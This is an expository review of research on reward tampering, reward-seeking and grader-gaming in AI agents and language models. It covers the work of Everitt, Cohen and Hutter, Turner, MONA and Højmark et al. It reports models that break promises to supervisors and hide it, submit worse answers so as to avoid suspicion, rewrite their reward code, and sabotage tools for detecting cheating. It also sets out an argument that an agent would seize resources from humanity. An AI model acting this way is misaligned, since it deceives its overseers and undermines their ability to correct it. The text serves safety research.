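A more serious limitation is that designers must describe what they want before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard imagines a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find something in its model that matches "John Smith" and "healthy", and it may find nothing, or the wrong thing. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues in response that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in simpler ways first, for instance by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of large errors, but an agent with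 an excellent model could still match the description to "John Smith's medical record lists him as healthy". It would then have reason to edit the record, and its accurate model would help it do so.

### Two places to tamper

Hibbard's agent has no reason to blind itself, but its designers may also want to change its goal later. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, usually a computer program, from tampering with its inputs. They look for designs in which neither would be an instrumental goal, meaning something the agent can bring about that would increase its observed reward. They draw the agent's situation as a network of causes. If no path from the agent's actions to its reward passes through a variable, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence that variable.

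In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two settings determine its reward:

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

People want only diamonds, so the agent's reward settings should be 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start out rewarding rocks instead. A user corrects the settings if the agent passes by, and the agent can also flip either one itself. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

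One remedy is current-reward-function optimisation. At time k, the agent judges all its plans by the reward function in force then, so it maximises Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Changing the settings no longer makes a given future look better, but it would still change what the agent does later. An agent that takes this into account will protect its present goal, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though it would always follow its present goal has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings. It accepts the correction and gathers diamonds, but it also has no reason to protect the right settings from accidents.

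Another remedy, closer to Dewey's, is an agent that tries to learn the reward function people intended. It goes to the user as soon as possible to find out. But it may ignore a correction that it considers uninformative. Designers also have to specify how people's feedback relates to what they want, because the agent never observes the intended reward. Everitt and colleagues add that wanting more information can be harmful, since such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

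None of this protects the reward function's inputs. In a second version of the example, the reward function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area, and the agent can add fake ones, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The ordinary agent fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal. The reward function is unchanged and would be correct if the view were accurate. Everitt and colleagues call it input tampering when an agent changes the relationship between the relevant facts and its observations in ways the designers didn't intend. Covering the camera with a picture counts as input tampering, but turning it to look elsewhere doesn't.

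In principle, a reward function with access to the agent's full history could solve this. It could reward the agent only for walking up one step, right one step and then stopping, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. But anyone who could write such a function could program the route directly.

Everitt and colleagues therefore develop Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards. The reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, an internal summary of what it has seen and done, instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped pictures over its own lens still needs to predict what it will see after removing them, so it has reason to track where the real diamonds are. The reward can then depend on those diamonds.

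One new difficulty is that the agent might change how it represents its beliefs. For example, the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1) could at first mean 90% confidence in one state and, after more training, 90% confidence in the other. A reward function that still interpreted the numbers the old way would then reward the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by having the agent judge its plans using its current way of forming beliefs and ignore the effects of later changes.

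The harder problem is getting the reward function to read the belief state correctly. If it misreads some states, the agent can score well by getting into those states. Belief-based rewards therefore need something like the honest reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted for the guarded diamond. The belief state must also contain the relevant fact, which requires that some possible observations reveal it. The agent's experience would give it no reason to represent a difference that never affects its observations.

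Combining these designs removes the incentive to tamper only under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the agent might change its reward function to persuade others that it will cooperate. The designs also leave open how to specify a good reward function. Everitt and colleagues still prefer them to isolating or encrypting the reward process, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences.

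### Why an agent might test where its reward comes from

The designs above assume that developers can choose what the agent maximises. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. They argue that the agent can never tell from its data whether its goal is the reward signal itself or what the signal is meant to report about the world.

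Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is a perfectly accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Cohen explains in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, that they use the box to set aside the problem of people misjudging the world. The argument therefore applies even if the evaluator is perfect.

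In all of the agent's experience, its reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. It can therefore fit the data perfectly with either a distal model, in which reward depends on the number on the box, or a proximal model, in which reward depends on what reaches the camera. The agent can test the two models by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent aims to control what the camera sees.

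The experiment is worth running even if the agent thinks the proximal model is very unlikely to be right. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 a day by improving the world and expects to run for 1,000 days. If the proximal model is right, a card showing 1 would earn it an extra 0.4 a day, or about 400 in total. If the agent gives this model only a 1% chance of being right, the experiment has an expected benefit of about 4, and the agent would lose at most a day's reward, 0.6, by trying it. The experiment remains worthwhile unless the agent gives the proximal model a probability below about 0.15%.

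The agent is right that its reward comes from the camera. People meant the reward to represent the state of the world, but no observation can show the agent that this is what it should pursue.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always make the camera slightly more likely to keep seeing a 1, by guarding it against asteroids, equipment failures and people. The agent would therefore compete with humanity for every available source of energy, and they think a sufficiently advanced agent would win.

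The conclusion that an agent will tamper depends on several assumptions. The agent must plan over a long period to maximise reward, using what it has learned about how its actions affect that reward. It must be able to think of both models and have no strong built-in preference for the distal one. It must also be willing to experiment when doing so loses little reward, and be able to interfere with its own feedback. For the tampering to lead to catastrophe, enormous power must also be attainable, and people must be unable to stop the agent from getting it. Cohen and Hutter find each assumption plausible, and they invite other researchers to design agents that violate them.

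### Does training produce agents that want reward?

Alex Turner rejects the assumption that a trained agent will choose its actions to get reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. He accepts that AIXI is a reward optimizer, since it is defined to maximise reward, and that it would take control of its own reward signal. But he doesn't think that systems trained by reinforcement learning approximate AIXI.

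In his example, people press a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat whatever led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it can predict that doing so would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to put less rubbish away. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button. It also lacks Cohen's reason for testing where its reward comes from, because finding out would not help it clean up.

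This reply is persuasive as a point about logic, since most people don't try to have as many children as possible, even though evolution favoured those who had more. But Turner has to assume that the robot came to care about rubbish. If the robot presses the button by chance early on, training will reinforce pressing it too, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what the button does.

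Turner's post is about methods that directly adjust the probabilities of actions. An agent that learns a model of what produces reward, and searches that model for the best plan, is much more like the agent Cohen and colleagues describe. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to Turner, reports that the writer gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of system developers will build.

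Turner, who also writes as TurnTrout, has since moved closer to his critics' view. He had argued that an agent would develop other goals before it knew what reward was. He no longer applies that argument to language models, because they learn about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Training could then strengthen their existing thoughts about reward. He still predicts that standard training alone will not produce a model whose main goal is reward.

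Turner has also said he would change his mind if a model trained in the standard way, in a variety of situations, chose reward more than 70% of the time without completing the task, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. Writing code that passes a test without solving the problem would not count. He calls that specification gaming, which is much more common in language models than tampering with the reward.

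An agent can tamper with its reward without wanting reward, so the dispute matters less for designing safeguards than it may seem. In a footnote to Turner's post, Quintin Pope writes that the robot would probably want control over the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values.

### Why caring about the world is not enough

Pope's robot and the agent that avoids the user to keep gathering rocks both value something in the world, and both would tamper with the feedback that could correct them. Valuing world states removes one motive for tampering, but others remain.

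Hibbard's result shows that an agent with such values wants accurate information for itself, but not that it wants anyone else to have it. His example includes no senses other than the agent's own. Everitt and colleagues point out that when the agent and its reward function share observations, tampering deprives the agent of information it may need. If they use different observations, the agent can falsify the reward function's and keep its own accurate. A backup agent could read the true state of the database while showing the engineer a false log.

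Even an AI with a good goal might tamper with observations. Suppose an AI wants the donor's village to have clean water, and its first attempt at repairs fails. If the donor would respond by cancelling the project, the AI may get more clean water in the end by bribing the inspector and trying again. It knows whether the water is clean, and it values exactly what the donor values. To rule out the bribe, it would also have to care about her being accurately informed, or about leaving the decision to her.

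A wrong goal makes the problem worse. If people want water that is safe to drink but the agent values water that looks clear, the agent has a reason to hide the difference, even with an accurate view of the world. Telling the agent that people disagree with its goal would not help unless its design made it treat their disagreement as evidence.

### Training that does not reward tampering

Developers can also change the training so that tampering gives the agent no advantage. This approach does not depend on whether Turner or Cohen is right, because it affects which actions training reinforces, whatever the agent values.

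Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed one such method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). The agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it draws independently from the same policy. The feedback is an evaluator's approval, a judgement of how good that second action would be in the long run.

Suppose a repair deserves approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 2 to any feedback recorded at the time. With ordinary feedback, a repair receives 1 and tampering receives 2, so training favours tampering. With decoupled feedback, an agent that tampers a quarter of the time adds an average of 0.5 to every judgement, whichever action the agent asked about. The repair then averages 1.5 and tampering 0.5, so training favours the repair by 1 point, the same as the difference in the approval they deserve.

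In general, let a be the action taken, a′ the action asked about, A(a′) the honest approval and C(a) the corruption that the action taken causes. A standard training update moves the policy π in the direction

E[∇ log π(a′) (A(a′) + C(a))] = E[∇ log π(a′) A(a′)]

The term ∇ log π(a′) is the change to the policy that makes a′ more likely. It averages to zero over the policy's own choices because probabilities add up to 1. Since a′ is independent of a, the corruption adds nothing to the average update.

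The method worked in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents could interfere with the objects that carried their feedback. But the proof requires that tampering affect the feedback on all actions alike. If an agent could persuade the evaluator to approve of tampering in particular, the corruption would depend on a′ and would no longer cancel. Evaluators also have to judge actions the agent did not take, so they can't see the results. Everitt and colleagues mention that several proposals for learning the right reward function use feedback on hypothetical actions, so this drawback is not unique to decoupled approval.

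A team at Google DeepMind led by Sebastian Farquhar took a different approach in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Tampering often takes several steps, such as covering a camera now and profiting later. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the earlier step, which makes covering the camera more likely. MONA instead trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

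Ordinary training: maximise rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA: at each step, maximise rₜ + A(sₜ, aₜ)

Here r is the reward, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and A is the overseer's approval of taking action aₜ in situation sₜ. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer considers promising. Covering the camera earns the agent nothing unless the overseer approves of it, no matter how much reward it would bring later.

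The team tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, while MONA did not. In another, a simple grid world, ordinary training produced an agent that blocked a camera to collect more reward than intended, and MONA again avoided this. The overseer could discourage the scheme without recognising it, as long as it saw no good reason for the step that set the scheme up.

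MONA also keeps the agent from learning good plans whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. This may matter little in tasks where people can judge each step well, but it could remove much of the benefit in tasks where an AI's main advantage is seeing further than people can. Cohen and colleagues include myopia among the approaches they have concerns about. MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that increases reward within a single step, such as a convincing false report.

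## Do trained models pursue the intended outcome or the grader's approval?

Good behaviour in training does not show what a model is aiming at. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gave the best-known demonstration, using the coin-collecting agent that had learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere in the level, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still get over obstacles, so it had kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place.

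This happened even though the reward was correct throughout training. Højmark and colleagues mention a similar medical case, in which a program seemed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

Moving the coin easily separated the two aims. Separating the intended outcome from the grader's approval is harder, because a grader usually approves of the intended outcome and a language model may detect when someone has arranged a conflict between them.

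### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model pursues the grader's approval by telling it in the prompt that the grader rewards one thing and the user wants another. In one case, a user asked a training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But some models recognize these prompts as tests. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Such a model passes the test even though it is seeking the grader's approval, which the test is meant to detect.

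*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on this work, therefore changes what models believe before testing them. The researchers trained models on thousands of invented news articles, textbooks and memos, all written as if some claim were true. One set described an OpenAI grader that gives higher marks to code with list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. Another described a fictional EU law that requires ordinary loops instead. The documents covered only what each party prefers and never showed an AI acting on it, because a model could copy behaviour it had read about.

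Most of the experiments concerned coding style, such as whether to use comprehensions or loops, or single or double quotation marks. Neither option is more correct, so a model has little reason of its own to switch.

At first, the researchers taught each model only one party's preferences, which didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started writing comprehensions. A model trying to help users could similarly assume that they like whatever the grader rewards. The researchers therefore taught each model two opposite preferences at once, for example that the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops.

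Even then, a model may write comprehensions because it always has, or because the documents brought them to mind. A second copy of the same model therefore learns the reverse, that the grader likes loops and users like comprehensions. If f is a feature of the code, G the grader and D the opposing party, then

Grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D doesn't − rate of f when D wants f and G doesn't

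Some invented numbers show how this works when f is the use of comprehensions.

| What the model does | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Users want comprehensions, grader wants loops | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the grader | 95% | 35% | +60 points |
| Mostly follows users | 35% | 95% | −60 points |
| Ignores both | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Gives both equal weight | 80% | 80% | 0 |

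With only the first copy, a model that ignores both parties might seem to obey the grader. Using both copies gives this model a grader gap of zero. But a model that gives the two parties equal weight also has a gap of zero, because the gap measures only how much more weight a model gives the grader than the other party. Comparing a plain right answer with a polished wrong one has the same limitation, since it measures only the difference between the outcome effect and the appearance effect.

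Before averaging gaps over many tasks, the researchers convert each rate R into log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate already close to 100% has little room to rise. In log-odds, a rise from 50% to 90% counts as 2.2, and a rise from 90% to 99% as 2.4.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap identifies the right party by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for that party, kept the cases where it did, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared to be its own goal, and trained it on the results. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. When the feature was comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of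 81 points over users.

The version trained to please users did less well, leaning slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks when the grader and users disagreed. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already leaned that way and that this version had learned its new aim least thoroughly. It had moved towards users compared with the original, so the method got the direction of the change right, but someone who saw only the final gap would have guessed wrong about its training.

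Changes between versions of a model are therefore better evidence than any single gap. Comparing versions also helps if the documents about the grader happen to be more convincing than those about users. That would make every version seem to favour the grader, but it could not explain why one version favoured it more than another.

A second check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming problems with unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5.

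Learning to cheat seems to have made the models attend more to the grader in general, beyond teaching them to edit test files. The invented documents never mentioned test files, and a model that had learned only to edit them would not be expected to change how it writes lists after learning what a grader likes. The evidence is weaker for Kimi K2.5, whose gap did not clearly grow on one of the four sets of tasks.

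### What changed while o3 was in training

The main experiment used four checkpoints of o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. The researchers retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style, every pair of parties and both directions. They tested these copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

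On average, the grader's advantage over each other party grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other parties, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become more willing to follow whatever they read, we might expect those gaps to have grown too.

That comparison doesn't rule out every other explanation. The early checkpoint may already have favoured the grader but absorbed the documents poorly. A later checkpoint that absorbed them better would then show a larger grader gap without favouring the grader more strongly, and the gap between users and the EU would stay small if it had little preference between them. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility and several others, including that later checkpoints reason for longer and so recall the documents more often, and found that none adequately explained the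 change.

The increase was large on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on more realistic programming exercises and on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why. The models may have recalled the documents less often on the latter two kinds of task, or those tasks may prompt less thought about graders.

### A promise to a supervisor

The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use an editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the job by any means and that OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

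| Checkpoint | Grader wants the job finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Over training, the share of promises o3 broke fell from 24% to 9% when it believed that honesty earned reward, but rose from 40% to 87% when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested only the first condition would have concluded that training had made o3 more honest. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the earlier one's on what it thought the grader wanted, and it mostly kept its promise even when it believed that the company's leaders would prefer it didn't.

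The late checkpoint had broken promises about as often before reading the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Only the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break promises much less often than before. The researchers suspect this was because all the documents discussed honesty and promises, which made the model think more about those topics.

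In one transcript, chosen for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded breaking a commitment as a failure. It also worked out that a grader would run unit tests and fail an unfinished program. It then promised not to use the tool, used it anyway and did not tell the user. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

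These figures describe checkpoints from before any safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training might teach a reward-seeking model only that graders now reward honesty. They mention earlier work in which training against deceptive behaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

### A replication that found no effect

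In December 2026, a researcher writing as vigji tried the method on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the increase in reward-seeking. Olmo 3's developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.

Perhaps this kind of training makes some models seek reward and not others, depending on the amount of training or the kind of tasks. But the documents may also have failed to change Olmo's beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could have either cause. The evidence for an increase during ordinary training therefore comes from one run of one model. The Redwood models are less direct evidence of one, because they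 had learned to cheat very openly.

### What siding with the grader does not settle

A model may pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, or because approval protects some other goal, for instance by helping the model avoid further training. The grader gap would be the same in both cases. The two kinds of model would behave differently when no grader had any power over them. A model with another goal would then have no more reason to please anyone, and it is hard to predict what a model that pursued only approval would do if there was nobody to give it.

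The o3 checkpoints answered 4 when asked for an odd number, but this is weak evidence about their long-term goals. Such an obvious cheat invites investigation, which could suggest that they had no long-term goal to hide. But a model with such a goal might still cheat this way if it expected, perhaps correctly, that nobody would bother to retrain it over something so small. Cheating might also have been rewarded so often in training that the model now does it without considering its other goals.

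A model can also side with a grader without valuing observations. When the late checkpoint used the quotation marks it thought the grader preferred, those marks really were in the program, so the program both met the grader's preference and appeared to. The experiment therefore showed whose preferences the model followed, but not whether it was trying to satisfy them or only to appear to.

In the nightly backup example, a model that sides with the engineer might be aiming to give her either working backups or a log that looks good. The grader gap would be large either way. To separate these aims, researchers could give two copies of the model the same belief about what she wants but different beliefs about what she checks. One copy would learn that she restores every backup, and the other that she only reads the log. If the model was aiming for working backups, both copies should make them.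 If it was aiming for her approval, the second copy might take shortcuts that don't appear in the log.

### Models that think about who is checking

Recent models sometimes reason about graders without any invented documents. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of copying any answers it finds would explain the first step but not the second, in which the model chose its result based on how it would look to someone else. This is much closer to tracking appearances than a preference for certain quotation marks is, although it is only one incident.

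Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. A tool that reads the model's activations also found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 and intervened on the model's internal representation of the grader. Suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was using it. However, the changes mostly affected style and presentation, and Anthropic did not find that the model became much worse behaved. A model can also be aware of a grader and still have good intentions, just as a student can know that a teacher will mark her essay and still write what she believes.

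METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the tests it would later have to pass. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. A narrow habit could explain this quite well. A model trained on thousands of programming problems with hidden tests will often have earned reward by looking for the tests, whether or not it pursues graders' approval in general.

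Some of the o3 checkpoints also frequently searched for the grading program and read it. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final actions at it in 39% to 42%. The increase found in the experiments with invented documents hardly appears here, perhaps because these tests made the grader so conspicuous that even the early checkpoint noticed it.

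### Tampering with the reward itself

A model could also go beyond pleasing the grader and change how its reward is calculated. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks where it could cheat, from flattering users to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it a new task with access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote this code to its own advantage in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of these, it also took steps to hide what it had done. A similar model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials.

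Practice at milder cheating therefore led to tampering, but a fairly narrow habit might explain it. Altering a checklist and altering a reward calculation both involve editing a file to get a better result, and a model could carry that habit to the new task without pursuing reward in general. The earlier tasks had also rewarded cheating by design, and tampering was still rare. Turner said he would change his mind if a model reliably chose reward over its task after standard training, and this result is far from that.

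In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in its own training. They made sure the model knew some ways to cheat on these tasks, and it learned to use them. When they later asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

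The model may have weakened the tool because learning to cheat led it to act like the kind of AI that would behave badly in other ways too. A habit of cheating on tests does not explain the behaviour well, because weakening the tool was not a way to pass any test. A simple desire for reward doesn't explain it either, unless the model expected the tool to reduce its reward later. The first explanation is supported by the finding that when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The effects of cheating can therefore depend heavily on how the model interprets it, so the amount of cheating alone is a poor guide to what the model is aiming for.

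### How reward-seeking could spread during training

These experiments started from models that already had some tendency to cheat or to think about graders. Another line of work asks when training would make such a tendency more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form it is

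Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an attempt at a task shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and z̄ is the share of attempts that show it. Training multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by a factor w, whose average is w̄. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if attempts with the trait tend to have a higher w than the rest.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts, and that these attempts succeed 80% of the time while the others succeed 60% of the time. If training doubles the weight of each success and leaves the weight of each failure at 1, the average weight is 1.8 for attempts that involve thinking about the grader, 1.6 for the others, and 1.62 overall. The covariance between thinking about the grader and weight is 0.018, so the share of attempts that involve it rises by 0.018/1.62, or about 1.1 percentage points, in one round. Thinking about the grader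 becomes more common because it is correlated with success, even though the reward depends only on success.

The paper demonstrates this with a very simple policy rewarded only for the quality of its actions. A trait became more common if it correlated with good actions and rarer if it correlated with poor ones. A trait that never appeared in the policy's outputs could not spread, however useful it would have been. Developers may therefore have some influence over reward-seeking through what a model learns before reinforcement learning.

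*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because thinking about reward can help on any of them, while a trick specific to one task doesn't help on the next.

Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds, and each round multiplies by 1.01 the weight of any strategy the model used successfully. Each task has its own trick, which starts with 10,000 times the weight of a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. The general strategy gains weight in every round, but a trick gains weight only in rounds on its own task.

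| Number of tasks | Growth of each trick | Growth of the general strategy | More common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000 times | 21,000 times | The trick, by 10,000 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 21,000 times | The trick, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.1 times | 21,000 times | The general strategy, by 1.9 to 1 |

*Physics of RL* describes a model in which reward-seeking can also become dominant from a very low starting point if the training is varied enough. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training must be.

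Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The researchers' tests on real language models confirm that the framework can account for how traits spread, but they don't show that varied training has produced reward-seekers in practice.

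The argument that varied tasks favor reward-seeking has a gap, because doing what the user intends also works across many tasks, so variety should favor it over narrow tricks just as much. If graders always reward what users intend, both strategies earn the same reward and training favors neither. If graders sometimes reward something else, reward-seeking earns more. So variety may determine whether a model ends up with a general strategy, while the quality of the graders and how common each strategy was to begin with may determine which one.

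A toy model by Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, supports the last point. In it, a model can come to rely on a strategy it happened to try early, because each success makes the model use that strategy more. Two models with the same rewards could then end up reasoning in quite different ways. This might be why o3 and Olmo gave different results, though nobody has tested that explanation.

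A trained model may also have more than one aim. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing language models by the computations that influence their actions in particular contexts, each of which training can strengthen or weaken separately. A model might think about graders when it sees unit tests, but try to be helpful when somebody asks for advice. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the kind of task. Their measurements mostly cover short programming tasks, where training had given o3 the most reason to think about a grader.
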